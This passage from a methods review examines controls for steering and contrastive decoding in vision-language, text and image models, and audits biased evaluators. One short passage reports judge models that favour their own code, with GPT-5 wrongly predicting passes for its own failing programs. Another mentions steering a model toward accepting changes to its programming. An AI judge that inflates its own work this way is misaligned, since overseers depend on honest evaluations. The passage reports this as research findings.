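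The constraint alone raised the accuracy of sampling by an average of 1.4 points across three models and three sets of questions, less than the 2.5 per cent that Yin and colleagues give in their text. The full methods added 2.0 points with the noisy image, 1.2 with discarded tokens and 0.9 with the misleading instruction. The constraint can therefore account for the whole gain from the last two methods and about 70 per cent of the gain from the noisy image. Some of the rest may come from the push towards "yes".

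The constraint has no effect when the baseline is greedy decoding. Against that baseline, the noisy-image contrast raised CHAIR-S, the share of captions that contain invented objects, from 21.6 to 25.4, and the discarded-token contrast raised it to 24.9.

### Real and invented objects inside the model

Bendre and colleagues tested whether the contrast responds to the error it is supposed to correct. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding on 9,000 POPE questions. The model answered "yes" correctly about 3,450 times and wrongly about 260 times. A useful correction would push wrong answers away from "yes" more than correct ones. The table shows the average push, measured as the change in the gap between the logits of "yes" and "no". The last column gives the chance that a random wrong answer is pushed away from "yes" more than a random correct one, where 50 per cent means no relationship.

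| Contrast | Push on wrong answers | Push on correct answers | Wrong answer pushed away more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy image | +3.32 | +3.60 | 52% |
| Misleading instruction | −0.17 | −0.06 | 64% |
| Discarded tokens | +1.61 | +3.11 | 69% |

The noisy-image contrast hardly separated the two groups, and it pushed 96.5 per cent of the wrong answers further towards "yes". The misleading instruction separated them by only 0.11, whereas the model's typical answer would have to shift by 3.16 to change.

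Discarding tokens did better. Bendre and colleagues dismiss this result because whether an answer was wrong explains less than 3 per cent of the variation in the push. That standard seems too strict, since only 7 per cent of the "yes" answers were wrong, and a group that small can't explain much of the variation unless it differs greatly from the rest.

The contrasts may separate the groups poorly because the damaged runs are not damaged enough. A simple classifier could still use the activations from these runs to rank a question about a present object above one about an absent object 78 to 94 per cent of the time. Information that both runs share largely cancels out in the subtraction.

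A weak test could also have missed a real effect, so Bendre and colleagues checked its sensitivity. They built an artificial correction that lowered "yes" whenever a classifier judged the object to be absent, and it scored 89 per cent on the same measure. They then added smaller and smaller amounts of it to each method's own push. The test could detect amounts 9 to 24 times smaller than the average push, so an insensitive test is unlikely to explain the result for the noisy image.

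### One constant for every question

On a yes-or-no question, the contrast amounts to adding one number to the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". Bendre and colleagues replaced that number with a constant used for every question, which can't contain information about a particular picture. The best constant gave 86.86 per cent accuracy, against 85.49 for greedy decoding. The contrastive methods reached 85.04 with the noisy image, 85.04 with the misleading instruction and 85.89 with discarded tokens.

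The best constant was chosen on the same 9,000 questions, which gives it a small advantage. A stricter test replaced each method's varying push with that method's own average push, without tuning. Accuracy rose from 85.04 to 86.48 for the noisy image and from 85.89 to 86.43 for discarded tokens, and fell from 85.04 to 84.93 for the misleading instruction. Varying the push from question to question therefore made the first two methods worse and helped the third by about a tenth of a point.

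The discarded-token contrast may still contain something useful. It pushes correct answers harder than wrong ones, so it might beat a constant if someone corrected its overall lean towards "yes".

### Noise in place of the contrast

Captions need a different control because the model chooses among thousands of tokens. Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with random numbers from a bell curve with the same mean and spread as the contrast's adjustments, and kept the plausibility constraint. The table gives CHAIR-S scores for captions of 500 images. Every method except greedy decoding sampled at temperature 1.

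| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling alone | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Noisy-image contrast | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Discarded-token contrast | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Noise matched to the noisy-image contrast | 51.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Noise matched to the discarded-token contrast | 51.5 | not tested | not tested |
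| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding produced the fewest captions with invented objects for every model. The constraint alone gave more than 90 per cent of greedy decoding's improvement for the two newer models and about half for LLaVA. Adding the noisy-image contrast to the constraint worsened the scores for all three.

These scores are not good evidence that noise improves captions. The noise matched to the noisy-image contrast typically changes a token's probability by a factor of about 1.5 or less, so this condition is close to the constraint alone. With 500 captions, a single score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could explain the gap between 51.4 and 53.4. The gap between 51.4 and the contrast's 57.2 is harder to explain by chance, especially since both are averages of three runs.

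Bendre and colleagues also measured how the contrast changed the scores of objects among the ten most probable tokens at each step. In seven of nine combinations of model and method, it moved the scores of most real and most invented objects in the same direction, which they take as evidence that the contrast doesn't distinguish the two groups. But raising both groups' scores is harmless if those of real objects rise more, because only differences between scores affect the probabilities. By that measure, the discarded-token contrast favoured real objects on average in all three models. It seems to contain some information about the image, though not enough to beat greedy decoding.

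The activation analysis covers only LLaVA on POPE, and CHAIR recognises only 80 kinds of object. The experiments are strong evidence against the noisy-image method, but they don't rule out that a better contrast would work.

### Replies from the field

The developers of the three methods do not appear to have published a direct reply, and some new work still omits the controls. *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) proposes a contrast with an image whose most prominent parts are covered. LLaVA's accuracy on POPE's random questions rose from 84.7 per cent with "regular decoding" to 89.5 per cent with this method, but the comparison includes neither greedy decoding nor a constant.

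Other papers also use greedy decoding as their baseline. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) reports that its decoding method still improves POPE and CHAIR scores under greedy decoding. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), also using greedy decoding, raised a total score for recognising objects, numbers, positions and colours from 605 to 660. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) improved LLaVA's average accuracy on POPE by 4.37 per cent over greedy decoding. However, its method also brought the share of "yes" answers closer to the correct share, so a constant shift towards one answer might have achieved much of the same gain.

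Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to a defence in *CONCOR*, though they accept most of the criticism. They removed the plausibility constraint and asked models which of five objects was in a picture, a task where a general push towards "yes" can't help. They checked whether the contrast raised the real object's score more than the average score of the absent ones. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it did so on 41.6 per cent of questions with the noisy image, 74.7 per cent with discarded tokens and 93.6 per cent with the misleading instruction. A fourth method, AvisC, which alters the visual information inside the model, reached 98.3 per cent. Sampled accuracy was 71.1 per cent without a contrast, 83.1 per cent with AvisC and 69.2 per cent with the noisy image.

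When Chen and colleagues then tripled the strength of the contrast, accuracy rose further to 87.2 per cent with AvisC but dropped to 63.3 per cent with the noisy image. AvisC also favoured the real object on at least 92 per cent of questions for all four models tested, whereas the misleading instruction did so on only 5.6 per cent for one of them. Contrasts evidently differ a great deal, so the failure of one is little evidence that the others fail.

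But lowering the temperature would probably pass this test too, because it widens any lead the real object already has over the average absent one. The answers were sampled, so part of AvisC's gain could come from ordinary sharpening. Comparing AvisC with greedy decoding on the same questions would show how much.

### Random vectors and reversed signs

For activation steering, the noise control is a random vector of the same length, added at the same layer and the same points in the text. If it works as well as the steering vector, the direction doesn't matter. Random vectors did not improve Xu's analogy scores, but they sometimes have an effect.

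Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had the open model OLMo-3.1-32B write long stories. They call an event social if it changes a relationship between characters, and they built a steering vector from a probe that predicted whether the next event would be social. Another model labelled the events in 100 stories per condition. At the second-highest strength, the vector raised the average share of social events by 17.1 percentage points, and reversing it lowered the share by 24.4 points. A random vector of the same length also lowered the share, by 6.6 points at that strength and 7.8 points at the highest.

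Measured against the random vector instead of the unsteered stories, the increase is 23.7 points and the decrease is 17.8. Steering clearly worked in both directions, but about a quarter of the apparent decrease could come from any disturbance to the model. Jung and colleagues used only one random vector, so we can't tell how much the effects of random vectors vary. If they had used 20, a steering vector that was no better than random would beat all of them only about once in 21 tries.

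A random vector of the same length as the steering vector may still disturb the model less. Later layers may respond strongly to some directions and barely to others, and a random vector may mostly point in directions that have little effect. A vector computed from the same examples with their labels shuffled would be a stricter control, because it would come from realistic activations.

Another control is to reverse the vector's sign. If a vector represents a trait, adding it should increase the trait and subtracting it should reduce it, at least while the text remains readable. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, Jung and colleagues found that strong steering in either direction lowered the share of social events in stories by Gemma-4-31B. At one strength, the share fell by 11.7 and 13.9 points, and most of the stories had degenerated. Text without recognisable events counted as having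 no social events. Someone who tried only the negative direction could have reported that it successfully suppressed social events.

The sign test is less useful when the score measures quality. If the unsteered model is already close to its best setting, steering it either way could make the answers worse, even if the vector represents something real. A gain with one sign and a loss with the other is good evidence that the vector matters, but losses with both signs can have several causes.

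### An equivalent prompt

One control replaces the vector with a prompt requesting whatever the vector is supposed to produce. This tests whether the gain requires access to the model's internals. Prompting can match many of the gains described earlier, including Xu's. The vector can still have a real effect when prompting also works, so this control is better evidence of how useful steering is than of how it works.

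The form of the prompt can also decide whether steering works. Pres and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards accepting changes to its programming. The steered model agreed to authorise a more formal tone when the question listed two possible answers. When the question had no list, it replied that it couldn't make the change without authorisation. A gain on multiple-choice questions may therefore not carry over to free writing, and needs a separate test there.

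### Do the gains carry over to other models?

A gain can pass all these controls on one model and still depend on something peculiar to that model. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested three methods that their developers had tried on only a few models.

One of the methods, DoLa, contrasts a model's last layer with an earlier one. Applying the model's final calculation to the activations at any earlier layer gives provisional next-token probabilities. DoLa picks the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones, and favours tokens whose probability has risen since that layer. It also uses a plausibility constraint. The method is based on the idea that factual knowledge enters in the later layers, so a late rise should mark a factual answer.

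Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on TruthfulQA and on FACTOR, which tests whether a model chooses the factual continuation of a news text. Both tests rank prepared answers by probability, so neither involves sampling.

| Model | TruthfulQA: unsteered / DoLa | FACTOR: unsteered / DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 / 32 | 58 / 63 |
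| Pythia 6.9B | 23 / 26 | 51 / 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 / 29 | 72 / 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 / 32 | 76 / 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 / 32 | 76 / 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 / 25 | 67 / 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 / 37 | 69 / 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 / 34 | 83 / 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 / 35 | 85 / 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 / 39 | 82 / 82 |

Only Llama 1, the family in the original study, improved clearly on both tests. The other results were poor even though Da Silva and colleagues reported the best of many settings for each model. They found a likely reason by tracking the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers of several models. Both stayed low until late in the network and then rose at the same layer, so earlier layers contained little information about which answer was right.

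The original study also contained a scoring error. It added up the contrast scores as if they were log-probabilities, without first rescaling them, so an answer's length could affect its score. Llama 1's score on a TruthfulQA measure of how much probability goes to true answers had appeared to rise from 0.41 to 0.64. With correct scoring it rose to 0.52, so the gain was less than half as large.

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace the examples in a prompt. A researcher gives the model several examples of a task, such as countries with their capitals, and extracts a vector from its activations. Adding or substituting this vector should make the model do the task without examples. The natural control is a prompt that contains the examples. Da Silva and colleagues ran this comparison on 11 tasks with up to 36 models from 14 families.

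With their original settings, function vectors reached at least 90 per cent of the accuracy of a five-example prompt in only 20 per cent of model-task combinations. A wide search over settings raised this to 52 per cent, and task vectors met the same threshold in 35 per cent. Counting the best layer for each combination inflates these figures. Da Silva and colleagues found no pattern in the models' designs that explained the differences.

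### Controls for a claimed gain

Not every control applies to every method. A gain passes all but the last of these controls if it remains when compared with the control. It passes the last if it remains when the experiment is repeated on other models.

| Control | What passing it rules out |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding of the unsteered model | The gain came only from avoiding unlikely tokens in sampled answers |
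| The plausibility constraint without the contrast | The constraint produced the gain |
| One constant added to every yes-or-no answer | The model merely moved towards the answer it had been giving too rarely |
| Noise, or several random vectors, of matched size | Any disturbance of that size would have worked |
| The same vector with its sign reversed, which should have the opposite effect | The score moves the same way whichever direction the vector points |
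| A prompt asking for the same result, tuned with equal care | Users could have got the gain by asking |
| The same method on several model families | The gain depends on one model's peculiarities |

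## Audits of the scoring methods

A steering method that passes these controls may still score well because of evaluator bias. Researchers test for this by changing one property of an output, such as its colours or length, and checking whether the score changes. The evidence of bias is strongest for images.

### Preference models and the guidance scale

*Guidance Matters* (2026) tested the preference models that developers commonly use to score image generators. The pictures came from Stable Diffusion XL, using CFG at several guidance scales. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", the preference model HPS v2 gave 31.45 at a scale of 5.5, 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20, although guidance that strong oversaturates the colours and adds artefacts. A rise of more than a point is large for HPS v2, since the best of eight newer guidance methods beat ordinary CFG by an average of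 only 0.8 points on a set of 100 prompts.

Raising the guidance scale changes many things at once, so the researchers also took 20 real photographs and altered only their saturation. HPS v2 and ImageReward, another preference model, each gave 14 of them significantly higher scores as saturation increased. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) trained an image generator to raise its HPS v2 score. After about 160 steps, the pictures became severely oversaturated while the score kept rising.

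Not every metric favours strong guidance. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) reports that HPS v2 tends to favour bright, vivid pictures, while the preference model PickScore tends to favour dim, muted ones. PickScore's preference for dim, muted pictures may explain an inconsistency in *Guidance Matters*, which lists PickScore among the biased metrics in its discussion although the score did not rise steadily with the guidance scale. An aesthetics predictor that scores the picture without using the prompt clearly did not share the bias and often gave lower scores to strongly guided pictures.

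However, the aesthetics predictor doesn't measure whether a picture matches its prompt, and stronger guidance improves that match. On GenEval, which checks pictures for the requested objects, colours and positions, ordinary CFG scored 55.8 per cent at a scale of 5.5 and 59.6 per cent at 14.1. Some of the rise in preference scores may therefore reflect a real improvement in how well pictures match their prompts.

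### Comparing methods at an equal guidance scale

Developers usually compare a new guidance method with CFG at one fairly low scale. If the new method amplifies the prompt's influence more than CFG does at that scale, HPS v2 will probably score its images higher even if the method does nothing else. *Guidance Matters* therefore measures how much ordinary guidance each method contains.

At each step, let u be the model's prediction without the prompt, c its prediction with the prompt, and m the prediction that the new method uses. CFG can only move along the line from u through c. The effective guidance scale is how far m has moved in that direction, measured in units of the distance from u to c:

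e = (m − u) · (c − u) / |c − u|²

Suppose each prediction consisted of two numbers, with u = (0, 0), c = (1, 0) and m = (8, 3). The effective scale e is 8, and the 3 is a change that CFG can't make. The researchers averaged e over all steps and then ran ordinary CFG at that scale. In this example, that means comparing (8, 3) with (8, 0), so any remaining lead must come from the 3.

The table shows the percentage of the time that each method's picture scored higher than CFG's. The first number in each pair is against CFG at a scale of 5.5, and the second is against CFG at the method's effective scale. The last column averages the win rates from HPS v2, ImageReward, PickScore, the aesthetics predictor and a measure of how well the picture matches the prompt.

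| Method | Effective scale (100 prompts) | HPS v2, 100 prompts | HPS v2, 3,200 prompts | Five metrics, 3,200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 13.5 | 90 / 74 | 91 / 72 | 70 / 62 |
| CFG++ | 8.9 | 82 / 68 | 83 / 66 | 61 / 53 |
| SAG | 8.1 | 75 / 59 | 80 / 64 | 60 / 53 |
| TDG | 8.3 | 62 / 48 | 67 / 47 | 56 / 48 |
| PAG | 6.0 | 61 / 48 | 68 / 65 | 53 / 51 |
| SEG | 6.1 | 60 / 56 | 70 / 66 | 52 / 49 |
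| FreeU | 7.5 | 52 / 42 | 63 / 50 | 47 / 42 |
| APG | 15.1 | 20 / 20 | 18 / 19 | 41 / 41 |

TDG was deliberately designed to have no real merit. It replaces half of the prompt's tokens with blanks and pushes the picture away from what the damaged prompt would produce. The researchers chose its settings to maximise its HPS v2 win rate and gave it a plausible rationale about a larger "search space". It beat ordinary CFG for 67 per cent of the 3,200 prompts, but for only 47 per cent when the guidance scales were equal.

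*Guidance Matters* concludes that most of the methods gain mainly from stronger guidance. The win rates averaged over five metrics support this, because only Z-Sampling stays well above 50 per cent at equal guidance scale. The HPS v2 results alone support it less well. On the larger set of prompts, five methods still won at least 64 per cent of the time at equal scale, and the win rates of PAG and SEG hardly fell.

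Z-Sampling alternates between denoising the picture with guidance and partly undoing that step without guidance. Its surviving lead suggests that it does something CFG can't, but two results weaken that inference. Ordinary CFG averaged 28.80 on HPS v2 when matched to Z-Sampling but 29.30 when matched to APG at a similar scale, so something besides the scale must have differed between the runs. The higher average almost equals Z-Sampling's 29.31. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, Z-Sampling beat ordinary CFG on HPS v2 for only 40 per cent of 100 prompts, even before the correction.

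APG has the opposite problem. *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced it to allow strong guidance without garish colours, but HPS v2 scored APG's pictures below ordinary CFG's about 80 per cent of the time. The aesthetics predictor rated the two about equally. *Guidance Matters* used no human raters, so it can't show which pictures people would prefer.

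The newer preference model HPSv3 has a similar bias. TDG's win rate under HPSv3 fell from 59 to 49 per cent at equal scale. Some developers now try to prevent this bias during training. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a preference model trained on about five million votes, with random changes to each picture's brightness, contrast and saturation.

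### Tuning settings to a preference model

Lim and Gandelsman (2026), in *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models*, trained a language model to pick an image generator's settings for each prompt. In one version, it chose guidance scales for Stable Diffusion 3.5 that raised HPSv3 scores. HPSv3 scored the resulting pictures above those made with default settings for 63 per cent of prompts. Gemini 3 Flash, a judge model that also checked whether the picture matched the prompt, chose them for only 42 per cent. HPSv3 tends to miss mismatches between picture and prompt. For a prompt that asked for black and white, it gave a colour picture 10.95 and a black-and-white one 9.28.

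Lim and Gandelsman therefore trained their main version on Gemini's judgments and had it vary the prompt while the picture formed. Thirteen people then compared its pictures with those from two other approaches, on two sets of prompts, and preferred its pictures 54 to 59 per cent of the time. Gemini's judgments also favoured the main version's pictures in all four comparisons, but at rates 4 to 11 percentage points higher.

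### Attractive faces

Some biases in preference models come from the people whose choices trained them. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 participants rank sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Participants tended to rank higher whichever of the two real faces they found more attractive, even when asked to rank by fidelity or quality. The tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

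The researchers then edited 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 photographs. For four of five preference models, attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any other attribute did (0.68 for HPS v2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS). The exception was ImageReward, at 0.30. Its human raters had received the instructions least concerned with personal taste. The edits could also have affected picture quality, but HPSv3's scores correlated with attractiveness on unedited photographs too, at 0.35.

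Steering can exploit this bias. A method called ReNO raises a picture's preference score by adjusting the random noise it starts from, without retraining the generator. Mannering and colleagues used it to raise HPS v2.1 scores on the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". The average score for the generator PixArt-α rose from 0.284 to 0.348, but the pictures stopped matching the prompt. A separate classifier's estimate of their attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87.

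### Length and formatting in judge models

Judge models that grade text have biases. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of them on pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. In 50 pairs, one answer used markdown (headings, bold type and bullet points) and the other put the same content in plain prose. In another 50, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The table shows the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other one, so 0 means no bias and 1 means the judge always chose the formatted or longer answer.

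| Judge model | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

With no ties, a score of 0.76 would mean choosing the formatted answer 88 per cent of the time. The two negative scores for length are small enough to be due to chance. Content also affected the judges' choices, since all five chose the complete version at least 88 per cent of the time when Soumik cut answers short instead of padding them. All five judges are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

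A preference for formatting is a bias only if readers don't share it, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57 per cent of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found closer agreement about lists, where its preference models disagreed with the majority of three human raters on only about 15 per cent of pairs.

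There is better evidence for other features. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. Across all the features, including lists, models disagreed with the human majority on 39 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choice. For jargon and vagueness, the preference models disagreed with the majority more than half the time. Judge models chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

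### Familiar wording and the judge's own style

Judges also tend to favour predictable text. Predictability is usually measured by perplexity, which is lower for text that a model can predict more easily. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compared answers in different languages, a judge model's preference for an answer correlated with the answer's relative perplexity at −0.3 to −0.4, a modest effect that accounts for 9 to 16 per cent of the variation. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found a related pattern in preference models for text. All ten models tended to score common words above rare ones when prompted for the best thing, and seven did so even when prompted for the worst thing.

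A judge's bias towards its own answers can be much larger. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) asked judges to predict which tests a computer program would pass, and compared their predictions with the results of running the tests. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly predict a pass if it had written the program itself as it was if an unrelated model had. For two Claude models the ratio was about 1.7. Most judges' ratios were close to 1 on a second benchmark, which used simple instructions such as avoiding commas.

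This need not be favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model may misjudge its own wrong answer simply because the problem is too hard for it. Pombal and colleagues controlled for difficulty, but GPT-5's failed programs may still contain subtler mistakes than those of weaker models. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), self-preference was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for quality and each judge's strictness, but it returned when labels identified the judge's own work.

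Self-preference matters most when a judge ranks different models. In a steering experiment, the same model usually writes both outputs, so this bias should raise both scores by similar amounts unless steering makes the text more or less typical of that model.

### Which of these properties steering changes

Changing the decoding method affects how predictable a text is. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) used a separate model, OPT-2.7B, to compute the average log-probability per token of GPT-2 XL's continuations of news articles. The average was −2.61 for nucleus sampling (a typical token probability of 0.07), −2.16 for contrastive decoding (0.12) and −0.47 for greedy decoding (0.63). A judge that favours predictable text would therefore tend to favour contrastive decoding over nucleus sampling.

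The effects of activation steering are less consistent. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering towards honesty left the length of answers about the same. Steering strongly towards compassion lengthened them from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 with one method, but not with two others. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) reports that steering changes how a text is organised and argued, including the depth of its reasoning, whichever behaviour it targets. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others and found widespread side effects. The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23 per cent of these effects, so experimenters can't rely on it to predict which other traits will change.

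Experimenters often steer towards vividness and warmth, which may also affect scores for other qualities. A halo effect of this kind could have occurred in Xu's analogy study. Even a score for a specific trait can depend on surface features. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the correlation between verbosity ratings and answer length was 0.87 for judge models and 0.44 for humans.

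### Correcting for length and style

Length-controlled win rates, which Soumik lists among existing remedies, correct for answer length after the judge has compared the answers. A statistical model estimates how a difference in length affects the odds of winning, then predicts the win rate for answers of equal length. Suppose steered answers win 60 per cent of comparisons and are always 100 words longer, and that 100 extra words alone multiply the odds of winning by 1.35. The corrected win rate is about 53 per cent. But if the steered answers are longer because they include a step that the others leave out, the correction removes part of a real improvement.

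Retraining the evaluator is another option. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave preference models extra training on pairs in which the padded, vague or otherwise altered answer was the wrong choice. The average gap between how often models and people chose such answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement between models and people on individual pairs fell less, from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent.

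Soumik had the judge reason through five criteria and compare each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. This raised agreement with human verdicts by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached 71 per cent. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, taking a majority vote of judges from different model families reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

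Length bias sometimes has little effect on the final ranking. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that judges of spoken answers favoured longer ones when people had rated two answers equally, yet the ranking of systems barely changed. Such ties made up only about a fifth of the data, and no system benefited consistently, whereas a steering method that lengthens nearly every answer would.

### When MAUVE and readers disagree

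The MAUVE metric, which compares a set of generated texts with a set of human-written ones, has ranked two decoding methods in the opposite order from readers. Su and Xu compared the contrastive-decoding texts published by Li and colleagues with texts from contrastive search. Contrastive search uses only one model and picks from its five or six most probable tokens, balancing each token's probability against a penalty for resembling earlier parts of the text.

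Four native speakers read pairs of continuations of 150 openings. In each pair, they chose the continuation that seemed more likely to be human-written, considering how coherent, fluent and informative it was. Some answers were ties.

| Text | MAUVE: contrastive decoding | MAUVE: contrastive search | Readers choosing contrastive decoding (%) | Readers choosing contrastive search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
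| News | 92.2 | 84.1 | 29.5 | 68.5 |
| Wikipedia | 91.5 | 78.0 | 33.0 | 65.0 |
| Stories | 93.2 | 84.7 | 32.0 | 67.0 |

Readers preferred contrastive search by about two to one for every kind of text, while contrastive decoding got the best MAUVE score each time. This may be partly because MAUVE was calculated from only the first 128 tokens of texts up to 256 tokens long. In Su and Xu's example, the contrastive decoding text keeps repeating "The Pentagon" and "The drones would likely", which becomes more annoying as the text goes on. The MAUVE scores may also reflect differences across the whole collection that readers comparing one pair at a time couldn't see. Su helped develop contrastive search, so an independent repeat of the comparison would be useful.

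Average log-probability, which Su and Xu call coherence, ranks contrastive search above contrastive decoding, as the readers did. But it ranks greedy decoding highest, despite its repetitive loops, so Su and Xu recommend balancing log-probability against a measure of repetition.

### Preference and quality

One reply to these audits is that quality is whatever people prefer, so if people like vivid pictures, a metric that scores them highly is working properly. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), which introduced PickScore, offers some support. People ranked pictures from three generators, each at guidance scales of 3, 6 and 9. Their rankings correlated at 0.92 with PickScore's and at −0.90 with those of FID, a metric that measures how closely a set of pictures resembles real photographs. The researchers suspect that stronger guidance makes pictures more vivid, which people usually like even though it makes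 the pictures less like photographs.

This reply doesn't help when a metric departs from what people prefer. People did not share the judge models' strong preference for flattery, and readers rejected MAUVE's ranking. It is still unclear whether metrics and people also disagree at high guidance scales, because HPS v2's scores kept rising up to a scale of 20, but the people in the *Pick-a-Pic* experiment saw no images made at a scale above 9.

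A metric can also match people's preferences perfectly and still fail to support a researcher's claim. Mannering and colleagues' participants ranked attractive faces higher for fidelity even when both faces were real photographs. A developer who used such rankings to claim more realistic faces would have shown only that people liked the faces. Likewise, if people prefer a new guidance method's pictures for their stronger colours, that doesn't show that the method improves on CFG, because raising the guidance scale would produce the same colours. The equal-scale comparison remains fair even if people prefer saturated pictures, because it gives both methods the same amount of ordinary guidance.

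## Measurements of diversity

When people or preference models score outputs one at a time, the average depends on how good each output is, not on how much the outputs differ. A hundred copies of the highest-scoring picture would average higher than any varied set of a hundred, so whether steering has made outputs more alike can only be measured on many outputs together.

### Spread, coverage and pass@k

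The most direct measure is how much the outputs for a single prompt vary. For text, a file-compression program gives a quick estimate, because repetitive text shrinks more. For images, the Vendi score estimates the effective number of distinct pictures in a set, so ten copies of one picture score 1 and ten unrelated pictures score 10. Outputs can vary little for reasons other than steering. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated samples from two fast image generators, SDXL-Turbo and Flux.1 schnell, looked surprisingly alike. The same models could still produce varied pictures when the team adjusted the random noise that each picture starts from.

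Random noise also has a large spread, so image researchers also measure coverage, which is how much of the variety in real photographs a generator reproduces. Recall is the share of real photographs that have a generated picture close to them. Precision is the share of generated pictures that have a real photograph close to them. Closeness is measured by comparing features, which are numbers that a separate neural network computes from each picture. A generator that makes only realistic pictures of golden retrievers has high precision and low recall when compared with photographs of many dog breeds.

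FID combines quality and coverage in one number, and lower is better. It compares the average and spread of features in generated pictures with those in real ones. If each picture had a single feature, FID would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose that feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in real pictures. A generator with the right average but a standard deviation of 0.5 gets an FID of 0.25, and so does one with the right standard deviation but an average of 0.5. FID alone therefore can't show whether a generator has lost variety or its average has shifted away from that of real pictures.

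Recall has weaknesses too. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) shows that the usual method strongly underestimates both precision and recall when the two sets come from the same bell-curve distribution. It also compared pictures generated at different guidance scales with a reference set made at a scale of 5. Recall peaked at 5, even though the pictures made with weaker guidance showed more varied scenery. Recall measures coverage of the chosen reference set, so a varied set can score badly if it varies in ways the reference set does not.

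For tasks with checkable answers, pass@k shows whether a steered model still finds solutions that it found only occasionally before steering. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of its attempts and another in 20%, and steering changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The table gives the average pass@k over the two problems.

| k | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
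| 5 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The steered model scores higher than the unsteered one when each gets one attempt per problem, and lower when each gets two or more. With ten attempts (k = 10), the unsteered model solves the first problem with probability 1 − 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or 0.999, and the second with probability 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 0.893. The steered model always solves the first and never the second.

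If steering had lowered the second success rate to 0.02 instead of 0, pass@10 on that problem would be 0.18, which still looks like a large loss, but pass@100 would be 0.87. CodeGen-350M's results with CFG followed the same pattern as those in the table, but on a smaller scale.

### What guidance costs in images

Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced CFG in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* as a way to trade variety for quality. They trained image generators on ImageNet, a large set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and made 50,000 pictures at each guidance scale. They reported FID and the Inception Score. The Inception Score is higher when a classifier can easily tell what each picture shows and when the pictures are spread over many classes, but it doesn't reward variety within a class. These are the results for pictures of 128 by 128 pixels.

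| Guidance scale | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unsteered) | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1.5 | 2.98 | 208 |
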